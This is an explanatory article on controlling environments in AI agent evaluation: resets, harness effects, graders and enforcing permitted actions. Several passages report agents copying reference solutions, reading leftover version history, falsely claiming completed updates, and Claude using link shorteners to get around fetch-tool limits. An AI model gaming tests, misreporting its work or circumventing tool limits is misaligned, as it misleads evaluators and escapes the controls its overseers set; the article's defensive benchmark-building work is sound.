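# Controlling the environment in AI agent evaluation: reset, permitted actions, independent grading and adversarial regression tests

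## What an agent environment is and what has to be held fixed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to complete a task. It might search a customer database, edit a file or fill in a web form, then read the result and choose its next step. Developers test agents by giving them tasks in an environment and scoring what they do. The environment is everything the agent can read or change during the test, such as files, databases, websites, services and simulated users. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and engineers use them to choose between models.

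A conventional test of a language model compares a written answer with a key. An agent also changes files and records, so the tester has to find out what it did. The score then depends on what the environment contained at the start, what the agent could do there and how the tester checked the result. If any of these changes unnoticed between two tests, the scores can differ even if the agents perform equally well.

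### One task, from reset to grade

Microsoft built ThinkingBox to test agents that handle office work such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a customer who wants a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, looks up the reservation and tells the customer that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. Anyone who read only the conversation would count the task as done, and the customer would discover the failure at check-in.

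A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Every run starts with a reset, which puts the environment into its starting state. For the quiet-room task, that state includes a booking with an empty list of special requests and an open support ticket. The agent then gets its first observation, the customer's opening message, and responds with an action, either a message to the customer or a call to one of its tools. The harness (many papers say "scaffold") is the software between the model and the environment. It passes each action on, returns the result as the next observation, and starts and ends the run. A second language model plays the customer. It has the booking reference and the details of the preference, but gives them only when the agent asks.

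A grader is the code, model or person that turns the evidence of a run into a score. Here, when the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the expected one, in which the booking includes the preference and the ticket is solved with the right resolution. A language model then checks only whether the agent's last message told the customer that the preference is subject to availability. An exact text match would not work because many wordings would satisfy that requirement. The run passes only if both checks succeed.

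The transcript is the record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment after the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction using a flight booking as an example. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The ThinkingBox paper gives this loop a formal shape. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define a task by its initial records, the user's goal, the available tools, the simulated user's behaviour and a list of hidden checks c₁ to cₘ. Each check returns 0 or 1, and the verdict is their product:

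V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check therefore fails the run, and the agent earns nothing for intermediate steps. The agent sees only messages and tool results, not the underlying records, which makes the task a partially observable decision process. It can therefore be mistaken about what it has done, and a grader that relies on its account will make the same mistake. In the simplest form of the hotel failure, the agent looks things up but never attempts the update. This made up 2.9 per cent of failed runs on average across the 14 models that Li and colleagues analysed. In 79.9 per cent of failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

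### The score as a function of five things

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model and the harness. For an agent test it helps to spell out three more arguments:

S = S(M, H, s₀, A, G)

Here s₀ is the starting state, including the simulated user's instructions. A is the action authority, the set of actions the agent may take, as the task states them and the environment enforces them. G is the grader. S is the expected share of runs that pass, since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. The difference between two models is then

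S(M₁, H, s₀, A, G) − S(M₂, H, s₀, A, G)

with the last four arguments identical in both terms. If one of them differs, the subtraction still yields a number, but the number mixes two effects.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how. They ran three models under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software projects. The minimal harness had no retries and no error recovery; the full one added context compression, self-checks and rollback. GPT-5.4 scored 55.0 per cent under the minimal harness and 63.5 under the full one, GLM-5.1 scored 52.5 and 65.5. Suppose one laboratory publishes GLM-5.1's result under the full harness and another publishes GPT-5.4's under the minimal one. GLM-5.1 seems to lead by 10.5 points. With all four cells known, the gap comes apart:

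65.5 − 55.0 = (65.5 − 63.5) + (63.5 − 55.0) = 2.0 + 8.5

GLM-5.1 under the full harness scores 10.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 under the minimal one. When both models run under the full harness, GLM-5.1 leads by 2 points, and the other 8.5 are what GPT-5.4 lost by running under the minimal harness. When both run under the minimal harness, GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 points, and GLM-5.1 gains 13.0 by moving to the full one. Neither split can be worked out from the two published scores alone. Even when both models use the same harness, the comparison holds only for that harness.

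Over the whole grid, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. With two runs per cell on 100 tasks, gaps of two or three points lie within sampling error, so the individual reversals of rank prove little. The harness effect is harder to put down to chance. Public leaderboard entries point the same way: *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026)

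 gives a median spread of 15.6 points for one model across harnesses and 12.0 points for one harness across models. These are associations in sparse data, as *Coding Agents Have Converged* acknowledges, and the effort each team put in may explain part of them. For customer-service tasks the evidence is thinner. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching only the harness moved GPT-4o's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on just 15 tasks.

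*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which the harness had a much smaller effect. Three open-weight models each ran under three harnesses on 642 repaired coding tasks. The harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in results, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. Scores for two of the models changed by less than two points between harnesses, and the third model's by 7.5. The two findings are probably compatible. Zhang and colleagues built their harnesses to differ sharply, whereas these three were working tools in general use. Two of the models also solved about 96 per cent or more of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to help. A tester cannot know beforehand how much the harness will matter, so they have to keep it the same or vary it by design.

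The remaining arguments can change a score just as much. Before SWE-Bench Pro was repaired, a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, only 237 of those successes remained, so changing what the agent could reach removed about a third of them. The starting state matters too. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading version history left over from earlier runs.

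The grader also has to be held fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" when the answer key listed "96.124991…". After repairs and a move to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 per cent. The grader, the task descriptions and the harness all changed, so we cannot tell from the two scores how much each change contributed.

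Even when models are tested under equal conditions, evaluators can misread why one scores higher. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that had started limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an engineer fixed the defect, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared.

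What has to be held fixed depends on what is being compared. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, liken comparing models to testing a wing in a wind tunnel, where engineers fix air density, temperature and flow speed so that only the wing varies. A company choosing a finished product wants the best combination of model and harness, so those two may vary together while the starting state, the authority and the grader stay fixed.

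Published scores are more reliable for comparing products, each a model with its harness, than for comparing models alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of the variation behind a ranking that reflects lasting differences rather than test conditions. For fixed pairs of model and harness, the share was 0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark. For models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding tasks could raise it by at most about 0.10 because there were too few harnesses.

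### When a score is right

Two scores can be comparable even when both are wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) gives two conditions for a sound result. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grade is positive if and only if the agent solved the task. A result can therefore be wrong because an agent without the ability can solve the task, because an agent with the ability cannot, or because the grader passes a failed attempt or rejects a successful one.

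The quiet-room task can illustrate all four breaks. If an earlier run has left the preference on the booking and the ticket solved, an agent that does nothing ends with the correct records, so the task no longer tests ability. If the booking tool rejects every update, no agent can succeed. Both are failures of task validity, and they can occur even when the grader reads the records correctly. Outcome validity fails when the grader accepts the agent's closing message as proof, which can produce a false pass, where a failed run is graded as a success. It also fails when the grader requires one order of tool calls and rejects a successful agent because it opened the ticket before the booking, which is a false fail. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

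Some false passes come from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward (the number the grader returns) without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, so behaviour within the scoring rules earns points without serving the goal, and the builder has to change what earns the reward. In the second, the rules may be reasonable but the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, and the builder has to close that route. A grader that relies on the agent's closing message is an example of the first kind, and a reference solution left in a readable folder is an example of the second. The term describes a result and doesn't imply anything about intent. An agent that wrongly believes its update went through will also pass if the grader reads only messages, but that false pass is not a hack.

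### When the score is also a training signal

Many developers use the same environments to train models. Li and colleagues used the ThinkingBox verdict as a reward and raised the pass rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, from 51.70 to 60.78 per cent. Their method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the behaviour in the above-average attempts more likely. Suppose that out of eight attempts at the quiet-room task, two update the booking, two only claim to have updated it and four give up. A grader that reads the closing message rewards the first four equally, so training reinforces false claims as well as real updates. In a test, this flaw would mislead whoever read the score, but in training it changes the model, which may then make false claims in other tasks.

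*Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that earned reward during training by retrieving fixes from a project's version history or copying existing code from elsewhere in the environment. The developers removed those sources and restored protected test files before grading. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes such behaviour as learning to optimise the fixed checker instead of solving the problem. Researchers can also induce it deliberately. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the experimenters built a training environment of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, known loopholes and instructions containing hints about the loopholes. To train comparison models that did not hack, they used the same environment with the loopholes closed.

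False fails can also bias training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) distinguishes a lost session, which the developers can drop or repeat, from a false zero, which the environment returns as a grade and the training process treats as a real result. False zeros tend to follow particular behaviour, so their effects do not average out. For example, if a grader times out on long answers and returns zero, training discourages long answers whether or not they are correct. According to Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation, the ThinkingBox version for OpenEnv, a common interface to agent environments, guards against this by reporting infrastructure failures separately and never converting them into failed tasks.

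### What a builder has to supply

Microsoft lists four things a task must provide before anyone can attribute the final records to a single run. A builder can use this list as a first specification.

| Requirement | In the quiet-room task | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known initial state and expected outcome | No special requests and an open ticket before; the preference on the booking and a solved ticket after | The tester cannot tell what the agent changed |
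| Controlled tools | The agent can change records only through the tools provided for the task | The agent may reach a passing result by a route outside the test |
| Responsive user | The customer gives the reference and preference only when asked | The test cannot show whether the agent gathers the facts it needs |
| Clean environment for every attempt | Each run begins from the same records, in a session of its own | One run's changes can help or spoil the next |

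The responsive user is the hardest of these to hold constant. ThinkingBox resets deterministically, but a language model plays the customer and may phrase its replies differently each time or supply a fact that is not in its script. Li and colleagues therefore audited 19,390 of the simulated user's turns to check whether the task material supported them. The model used to play the customer is also part of the test conditions. In the τ-bench comparison in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout and was also one of the three models evaluated.

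The list omits the harness, which a tester comparing models must also hold fixed. It also only implies that the agent must not see the expected outcome. ThinkingBox hides that outcome by giving the agent and the grader different views of the same session. The agent can list its tools, call them and send messages, while the customer's private details, the source of the checks and the record of side effects stay inside the environment.

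## Fixing the starting state and restoring it before every run

An agent's result can depend on details of the starting state, s₀ in the formula for a score, that are much smaller than the files and database records builders tend to think of first when fixing it. When OpenAI tested its computer-using agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, the bar of application icons was on the right of the screen instead of the left. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* reports that this slightly improved the agent's performance.

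### What the starting state contains

A reset restores only the parts of the environment that its designers included, so changes to any other part can carry over into the next run.

| Part of the state | How it can leak into the next run |
|---|---|
| Files | One agent leaves a finished report in a folder, and the next agent copies it |
| Database rows | A leftover booking takes the last free room, so the next agent cannot book it |
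| Processes | A spreadsheet program that is still open locks a file, and the next agent cannot save |
| Browser sessions and cookies | The browser stays logged in as an administrator, and the next agent can open pages that an ordinary customer cannot |
| Caches | A stored copy of a page lists goods that the restored database no longer contains |
| Accounts | One agent changes the account's language, and the next meets an unfamiliar interface |
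| The clock | A purchase that a customer could return last month is now too old to return |
| Random seeds | A random generator carries on from where it stopped and gives the next run different customers |
| Outside services | Earlier runs use up a search service's quota, and the next agent gets errors |
| The agent's own memory | Notes from one run tell the agent where it found the answer last time |

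Even if nobody changes the environment, a task written in March may make no sense in September because the date has changed. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers desktops, phones and the web, gives its date-dependent applications a fixed date. In the banking application, today is always 1 June 2026, so "next week" means the same dates in every run and a scheduled transfer is still pending.

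The agent's memory is usually stored outside the environment, in the harness or with the model's provider, so rebuilding the environment doesn't clear it. *Environment Maps* (2026) suggests how much such memory could help. On 812 web tasks, a baseline agent succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 23.3 per cent when it had records of people using the same websites and 28.2 per cent when it had a structured map of the sites. This knowledge was supplied deliberately, but an agent that keeps notes between runs could collect something similar, giving its later runs an advantage over earlier ones. A tester who wants to measure learning across tasks can leave the memory in place, but the order of the tasks can then affect the results.

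### Ways to reset

| Method | What it restores | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a container | Files, databases and processes inside the container | Seconds to a minute for each website, and storage for the original | Data kept outside the container, outside accounts, the clock |
| Restore a virtual-machine snapshot | The whole disk, and open programs if the snapshot includes memory | Much memory and disk traffic | Outside accounts and services, the clock |
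| Roll back a database | Rows and tables | Small when little has changed | Files, caches, browser sessions, messages already sent |
| Start fresh processes | Everything the old processes held in memory | Start-up time | Anything the processes wrote to disk or sent elsewhere |
| Use a website replica | The site's data, and its date if the builder fixes it | Building and maintaining the copy | Browser data outside the site's own storage, changes in the real site |

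A container packages a program with the files and settings it needs and runs it apart from the rest of the machine. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of 812 web tasks, hosts its own websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for software projects, and runs each in a separate container. Each container starts from an image, a stored original that holds all the site's data. To reset a site, the tester deletes the running container and starts another from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The paper argues that the delay matters little because many tasks only read information and need no reset.

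In practice, the shared websites have been harder to manage. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software that runs WebArena and similar benchmarks and resets the sites between agents. Within one agent's run, the software relies on a list of which tasks must come before others, so that one task does not spoil another. This limits the tester to two to four tasks in parallel. AI Alliance's registry entry *WebArena Verified*, which covers the repaired version of the benchmark, also sets a maximum of four parallel tasks. Even with a fixed order, two agents can begin the same task with the sites in different states, because what each earlier task leaves behind depends on what the agent did in it.

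OSWorld gives the agent a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and restores it from a snapshot, a saved copy. A snapshot covers far more than a container does, but *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) reports that each agent needs 20 gigabytes or more of memory and that every reset causes heavy disk traffic. Many tasks share a snapshot, so the harness must also prepare each task separately. One task record on Hugging Face names a snapshot, then lists steps that download a prepared mailbox, unpack it and open the mail program. The grader for that task reads its result from Google Drive, an outside account that no snapshot covers. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page warns that eight tasks involving Google Drive may fail during set-up because of network problems, and most evaluations leave them out.

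Setup can fail even after the snapshot has been restored correctly. In one OSWorld task, a script presses the down key eight times to place the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor is still loading, the agent starts with the cursor in the wrong place. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the team repaired the benchmark, including by making the setup wait until the file had finished opening. On newly started cloud machines, the office software had sometimes taken a full minute to open.

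Shen and colleagues therefore reset the environment in several steps. The harness first restores a baseline using a snapshot on Linux, a stored disk on Windows, a cloned machine on macOS, a cloned simulator for iPhones, and commands that clear the applications and device settings on Android. It then adds the task's records, opens the applications and checks the starting state before handing control to the agent.

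Rolling back a database is quicker than any of this, and it suits an environment where only the database can change. But a rollback may not restore everything in the database. PostgreSQL, for example, does not reset its ID counters when it rolls back a change. If one run creates order 36 and the harness rolls it back, the next run's new order may be number 37, and a grader that looks for order 36 will fail a correct run.

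### A ThinkingBox session from start to teardown

ThinkingBox, the Microsoft system behind the quiet-room task, uses fresh processes. Its tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. A program called the Session Proxy starts these servers, passes calls to them and shuts them down.

When a tester launches a task, ThinkingBox combines the task's own records with those shared by all tasks in its business domain, and selects the tools the agent may use. The proxy then opens a session with its own ID and starts one process for each server. The travel domain needs only one process because its booking, support, customer and payment tools share a server. An initialisation call loads the starting records into each process. The agent never sees the tool used for this call, or the two other tools that the proxy reserves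 for collecting results and teardown.

During the conversation, the proxy routes every tool call to the right process. At the end, the harness collects the records and side effects from each server and passes them to the checks with the transcript. The quiet-room check compares hashes of the final and expected databases, where a hash is a short code that changes if any of the data change. The proxy runs the teardown call and stops the processes only after the checks are done, because teardown destroys the records that the grader needs.

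Teardown also happens when a run fails, so if an agent crashes after changing the booking but before closing the ticket, the next attempt won't see the change. Each parallel attempt has its own session ID and processes, so twenty agents can update the same booking at once, each in a private copy. Microsoft ran every task 20 times for each model, which would take far longer on shared websites that allow only a few tasks at a time.

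Shared sites also make retries risky. BrowserGym restarts a task up to three times after a system failure, such as an unresponsive server. If the failed attempt changed the website, the retry starts from a half-finished task unless someone resets the site first.

ThinkingBox can load its companies' records at every start because the companies are fictional and the records are small. It cannot control changes that providers may make to the models behind the agent and the customer.

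### Live websites and the drift of benchmarks

A tester cannot reset a live website because its owner controls the database and other people keep changing it. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to avoid live sites. The tester cannot make a product go out of stock to test how an agent responds, and an agent that completes a purchase spends real money. Live sites also try to block automated visitors, and may show a different language or layout depending on the visitor's country.

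OSWorld shows how much this can damage a benchmark. Before its release in April 2024, the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Fifteen months later, users had reported about 300 problems, and roughly ten people worked for two months to repair them. Some had nothing to do with the web, such as vague instructions and graders that accepted only one of several good answers. But many came from websites that had changed since the team wrote the tasks:

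- The speed-testing site speedtest.net removed the export function that a task needed.
- A car-rental site began to ask visitors to prove that they were human.
- NBA.com refused connections from some regions.
- Tasks that involved bookings ran past the dates for which bookings were possible.

XLANG Lab updated the checks, replaced some heavily guarded sites with similar ones, and extended booking periods from four months to eight or more. These repairs last only until the sites change again, and the team recommended simulated websites for future benchmarks. Google Drive, which stored the task setup files, had also caused failures by blocking everyone's downloads whenever demand was high, so the team moved the files.

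The July 2025 repairs changed both graders and task instructions, so scores from before and after them come from different tests, although many people still call both OSWorld. XLANG Lab describes its changes as mostly to the graders, with new instructions only where necessary. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, found that the release had altered most task instructions, and that about 10 per cent had changed again since. Epoch AI also found that about 10 per cent of the tasks still relied on live data from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and its grader checks for items at exact positions in the page, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass.

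WebArena's websites could not drift in this way because the testers ran them from stored images. Its repaired version, *WebArena Verified*, kept the containers but corrected instructions and graders across all 812 tasks. Stored websites can still become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) dropped 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they required could not be downloaded. It also dropped questions from a second benchmark, which uses live sites, because the pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer. Testers who want to repeat an evaluation a year later should keep copies of every image and data file.

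Naming the exact benchmark release also helps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the 24 June 2026 version of OSWorld 2.0, which includes the task definitions, files, machine image and simulated websites. But the release did not fix the model that plays the user, and *LongHorizon-Harness* used qwen3.7-plus as both agent and user.

### Replicas in place of live sites

REAL has 112 tasks on copies of 11 well-known websites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and Uber. Garg and colleagues fixed the prices, stock, messages and dates, logged the user in beforehand and removed the tests that block automated visitors. Each site saves its changes in the browser's local storage, so two agents with separate browsers can't disturb each other.

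Each site has special URLs for controlling a run. One sets the starting conditions, which may include slow responses or a taxi service that fails to find a driver. Another shows the difference between the starting state and the current one, and a third resets the site's storage to its default. This reset doesn't clear other data the browser keeps, so the tester should also start each run with a new browser profile.

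These copies take work to build and space to store. WebArena's Wikipedia takes up 89 gigabytes, and *TimeWarp* (2026) estimates that six versions of it would need about half a terabyte. Both storing and building copies are getting easier, however. The PyPI page for *WebArena-Verified* announced images up to 92 per cent smaller in February 2026, and *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses language models to clone real websites automatically. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 31 websites built for its 108 tasks, among them mail, banking and team chat. They are filled with a single user's records, so that names, dates and amounts agree across sites.

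A replica or stored copy keeps the content fixed, but a model may score differently on it than on the live web. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran models on matched search tasks, both with live access and with fixed copies of the material, and the results differed substantially. The paper does not attribute the difference to changes in the web alone, since the copies also presented the material differently. A fixed copy is still better for comparing two models, because both get the same evidence.

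### Showing that a reset works

A builder can test a reset before running any language model in the environment. CUBE, a draft standard from Lacoste and colleagues that would let any test platform run any agent benchmark, includes part of what is needed. It defines common commands to start a task, reset it with an optional random seed and close it. It also requires every benchmark to supply a few debugging tasks and a scripted agent that is certain to solve them. Its stress test checks that parallel tasks stay separate and that resets are idempotent, meaning that a second reset changes nothing further.

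Idempotence alone proves little. A reset that never clears the cache passes, because the second reset leaves the same old cache in place as the first. A stronger procedure compares every starting state with a newly built one and then looks for effects of one task on another:

1. Build the environment from nothing and compute a separate hash for each part: the file tree, every database table, the browser storage, the list of running programs. Record the date, the seeds and the software versions.
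2. After every reset, compute the hashes again before the agent takes control. If one differs, stop the run and record a fault in the environment, not a failure by the agent.
3. Write a scripted agent that completes each task. Run every task by itself in a newly built environment, twice, and keep the grades as a baseline. A grade that differs between the two points to randomness, which the builder has to deal with separately.
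4. Run all the tasks one after another with the normal reset between them, then in the reverse order, then with each task twice in succession. Compare every grade with the baseline.
5. Repeat with scripts that stop halfway, since failed runs leave different things behind, and with as many parallel runs as the real test will use.

Some data, such as the time of the last login, change legitimately, so the builder has to exclude them from the hash. The list of exclusions should be short, because the hash will not reveal a leak in an excluded part. Hashing each part separately, rather than the whole environment at once, also shows where a fault lies.

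The reordering in step 4 catches leaks in places that nobody thought to hash. Write r(t, π) for the grade of task t when the script works through the tasks in order π. If the reset works, then

r(t, π) = r(t, alone) for every task t and every order π

Running the tasks in one order and then in reverse puts each task both before and after every other. Random orders are less efficient, because after k of them the chance that two given tasks have always run in the same sequence is 2^(1−k), which is still 1 in 16 after five orders. The baseline also matters, because comparing the two orders only with each other can miss a failure. If tasks on both sides of a third one leave behind the same kind of changes, the third fails in both orders and its grade stays the same.

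Running the tasks in two orders may not catch a leak that affects only the next run, such as a login that expires after a few minutes. With n tasks, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs in which one task directly follows another. Each order covers n − 1 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least n orders. That is practical for a dozen tasks, but with several hundred, a builder might cover only the pairs that use the same records.

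A scripted agent has no memory, so these tests can't detect notes that a real agent carries over between runs. The tester can check for such notes by giving the real agent a made-up code word in one run and asking for it in the next.

### "Cancel my latest order"

Suppose a customer has placed 35 orders with a shop, and the latest, order 35, has not shipped. Task A asks the agent to buy a desk lamp. Task B asks it to cancel the customer's latest order, and the grader checks whether order 35 is cancelled. The builder has forgotten to restore the table of orders between tasks.

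| Sequence | Latest order when B begins | What the script does in B | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, new environment | 35, open | Cancels order 35 | Pass |
| A, then B | 36, open | Cancels order 36 | Fail, although the script did the task |
| B, then A | 35, open | Cancels order 35 | Pass |
| B, then B again | 35, already cancelled | Finds nothing to cancel | Pass, although the script did nothing |

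Reversing A and B exposes the leak by changing B's grade, but only if the script looks up the latest order, as an agent would. A script hard-coded to cancel order 35 would pass in every sequence. When B runs twice, its grade stays the same, so the sequence test misses the leak, but the hash of the order table no longer matches before the second run.

In a real evaluation, this fault would do more than lower everyone's score. Say that the tasks run in random order, so that A comes before B half the time. An agent completes purchases with probability q and, in a clean environment, cancels the right order with probability p. Its measured success on B is then

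p × (1 − q/2)

If two agents are equally good at cancelling (p = 0.8), one that completes 90 per cent of purchases scores 0.44 on B, while one that completes 30 per cent scores 0.68. The agent that is better at buying therefore appears much worse at cancelling.

Restoring the order table before each run fixes the problem. Changing the grader to accept order 36 as well would fix only this sequence, and grading would fail again when an earlier run has left two lamps. As a useful second safeguard, Shen and colleagues' applications log events such as purchases, so the grader can tell whether an action belongs to the current run. Even after the table is restored, the shop's "recent orders" page may come from a cache that still lists order 36. The database hash would then match, but the script would try to cancel an order that no longer exists, and the order test would show the failure.

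### The same state every time, or a new one

Restoring exactly the same state before every run makes memorisation easier. If the latest order is always order 35, an agent whose training included the task can go straight to that order without checking which is the latest. WebArena's tasks have no random variation, whereas some task templates in WorkArena, a benchmark set in business software, have thousands of possible configurations. A reset also restores the builder's mistakes, including any answer left in the starting files.

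Random seeds make it possible to have variation and still repeat a run exactly. Each seed produces one starting state, with its own customers, dates and order numbers, and the grader works out the expected result from the same seed. The harness can restore that state whenever it needs to. To compare two models, the tester gives both the same K seeds and averages the differences:

D = (1/K) × Σ [S(M₁, sₖ) − S(M₂, sₖ)]

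Here sₖ is the starting state from seed k, and the harness, authority and grader stay fixed. If a seed produces an easy task, both models get it, so the comparison remains fair. If each model had its own random seeds, chance differences in task difficulty would also affect the measured difference between the models.

Builders can also vary the conditions around the records. *TimeWarp* tests agents on several versions of the same websites. *WAREX* adds website failures to WebArena, REAL and a third benchmark, and success rates fall significantly. A score from an undisturbed replica therefore probably overstates how well an agent would do on unreliable sites. In *OSWorld 2.0*, new emails or chat messages can arrive while the agent is working. Two runs are comparable only if those messages have the same content and trigger, so their schedule is part of the starting state.

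Whether to test on one fixed starting state or many depends on the purpose. An engineer checking whether a change to the harness broke something needs exactly the same state before and after the change. A claim that a model can cancel orders in general needs many states, including some the developer has never published. If a model does much better on the published state than on new ones that are no harder, memorisation is a likely explanation. The scripted agent can confirm that each new state is solvable, but judging how hard it is requires other models or people. Each added seed also needs its own hashes and baseline run.

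## Setting and enforcing what the agent may do

Two agents that start from identical records still take different tests if one can do things the other cannot. The task instructions state what an agent may do. The tools, accounts and network rules determine what it can do, and the set of actions they allow is called its action space. The instructions should match the action space unless the tester wants to know whether the agent obeys a rule that no software enforces.

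### Four combinations in the hotel task

Suppose the instructions for the quiet-room task allow the agent to look up the customer's own booking, edit its special requests and close the support ticket. They forbid it from changing the room or the price, or opening anyone else's booking.

| Combination | Example | Effect on the result | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and possible | The agent adds the quiet-room preference to the booking | The result depends on the agent's ability | Keep the record of the call as evidence |
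| Permitted but impossible | The agent tries to close the ticket, but its account has no right to change tickets | Every agent fails, however able (an unfair failure) | Grant the right and discard the old grades |
| Forbidden but possible | The agent moves the customer to a quieter, dearer room, because the update tool accepts changes to any field | The agent breaks a rule and may still pass | Log the violation and usually close the route |
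| Forbidden and impossible | The agent asks for another guest's booking and the tool refuses | The agent loses a step | Log the attempt and return a clear refusal |

A blocked action lowers an agent's score just as the agent's own mistakes do. Suppose the environment blocks a necessary action in a share u of the tasks, and an agent would pass a share p of all tasks if nothing were blocked. If the blocked tasks are as hard as the rest, the agent scores p × (1 − u). With u = 0.1, two agents that would otherwise score 0.90 and 0.70 score 0.81 and 0.63, and the gap between them narrows from 20 points to 18. When every model fails a task at the same step, the builder should check the permissions before attributing the failure to the models.

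A violation affects the grade only if it leaves a trace that the grader examines. Moving the customer to another room changes the database, so the run fails when the grader compares the database with the expected records. If the lookup tool also opened other customers' bookings, an agent could read one without changing the database, and the run could pass. The harness therefore has to log every tool call with its arguments, including calls the environment refused.

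Failing every run that contains a violation gives a different score from blocking the shortcut and running the task again. A log can show that an agent took a shortcut, but a new run is needed to find out whether the agent can succeed without it. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, a model still solved about two thirds of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose solutions it had previously copied from there. If they had only disqualified the copied solutions, all of those tasks would have counted as failures.

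Some forbidden actions should stay possible. A hotel may let its agent refund a guest under certain conditions, and the evaluation may partly test whether the agent can judge when those conditions hold. The refund tool can enforce a maximum amount, but if it also rejected every undeserved refund, the agent would no longer have to make that judgment. It is reasonable to leave such an action open as long as a violation affects only records that the next reset restores.

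The instructions also need a rule for actions they do not mention. Nobody can list everything an agent with a command line might do, so it is simpler to list what the task allows and forbid the rest. Without such a rule, a reviewer who finds an unexpected action cannot tell whether it was a violation or an unusual solution.

### The controls

The tool list is the broadest control. The quiet-room agent needs to look up a booking, update it, change a ticket and send messages, so the list the model reads should omit the refund tool. The harness also has to reject calls to anything outside the list, because a model may call a common tool even when it isn't listed.

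A tool can restrict its arguments, which are the values an agent fills in when it calls the tool, such as a booking reference. The booking tool can accept changes only to the special requests field. It should also take the customer's identity from the session, so the agent cannot choose whose booking it edits. Web tools need similar limits. Willison (2025) describes a fetch tool that refuses to open web addresses the model has made up. This blocks a common way of leaking private data, in which the model writes the data into an address and then requests that address. But the tool still opens addresses that appear in user messages, and many applications paste text from strangers into those messages.

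An agent can also use redirects to get around a limit on addresses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortened link forwards the request to another page, so checking only the address the agent supplied doesn't control where the request ends. The tool has to apply the same check after every redirect.

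Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program act for an account. Each should give access only to the records the task needs and expire when the run ends. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, recommends in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) that testers use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. The key that the harness uses to call the model should stay outside the environment, because an agent that could read it might make calls that the harness never records.

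File permissions determine what the agent can read and change. If the hotel's refund policy is a file, the agent must be able to read it but not edit it, or it could rewrite the policy and then follow the new version. A coding agent needs write access to the source code it has to repair, but seldom to anything else.

The other limits depend on the agent's user privileges, because a program running as administrator can change file permissions and switch off network rules on the same machine. The agent's programs should therefore run under an ordinary account, and the builder should enforce network rules from outside the machine. If a task needs extra software, the builder can install it before the run instead of giving the agent administrator rights.

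The safest default for network access is no connection except the one that carries the model's messages. If a task needs particular sites, the builder can allow those and block the rest. The block has to cover every machine the agent can control, since a sealed container gives no protection if the agent can log in to a second machine that is online. The rules should also cover what the agent can do on a permitted site, because a site that lets it download code may also let it publish code and write to strangers.

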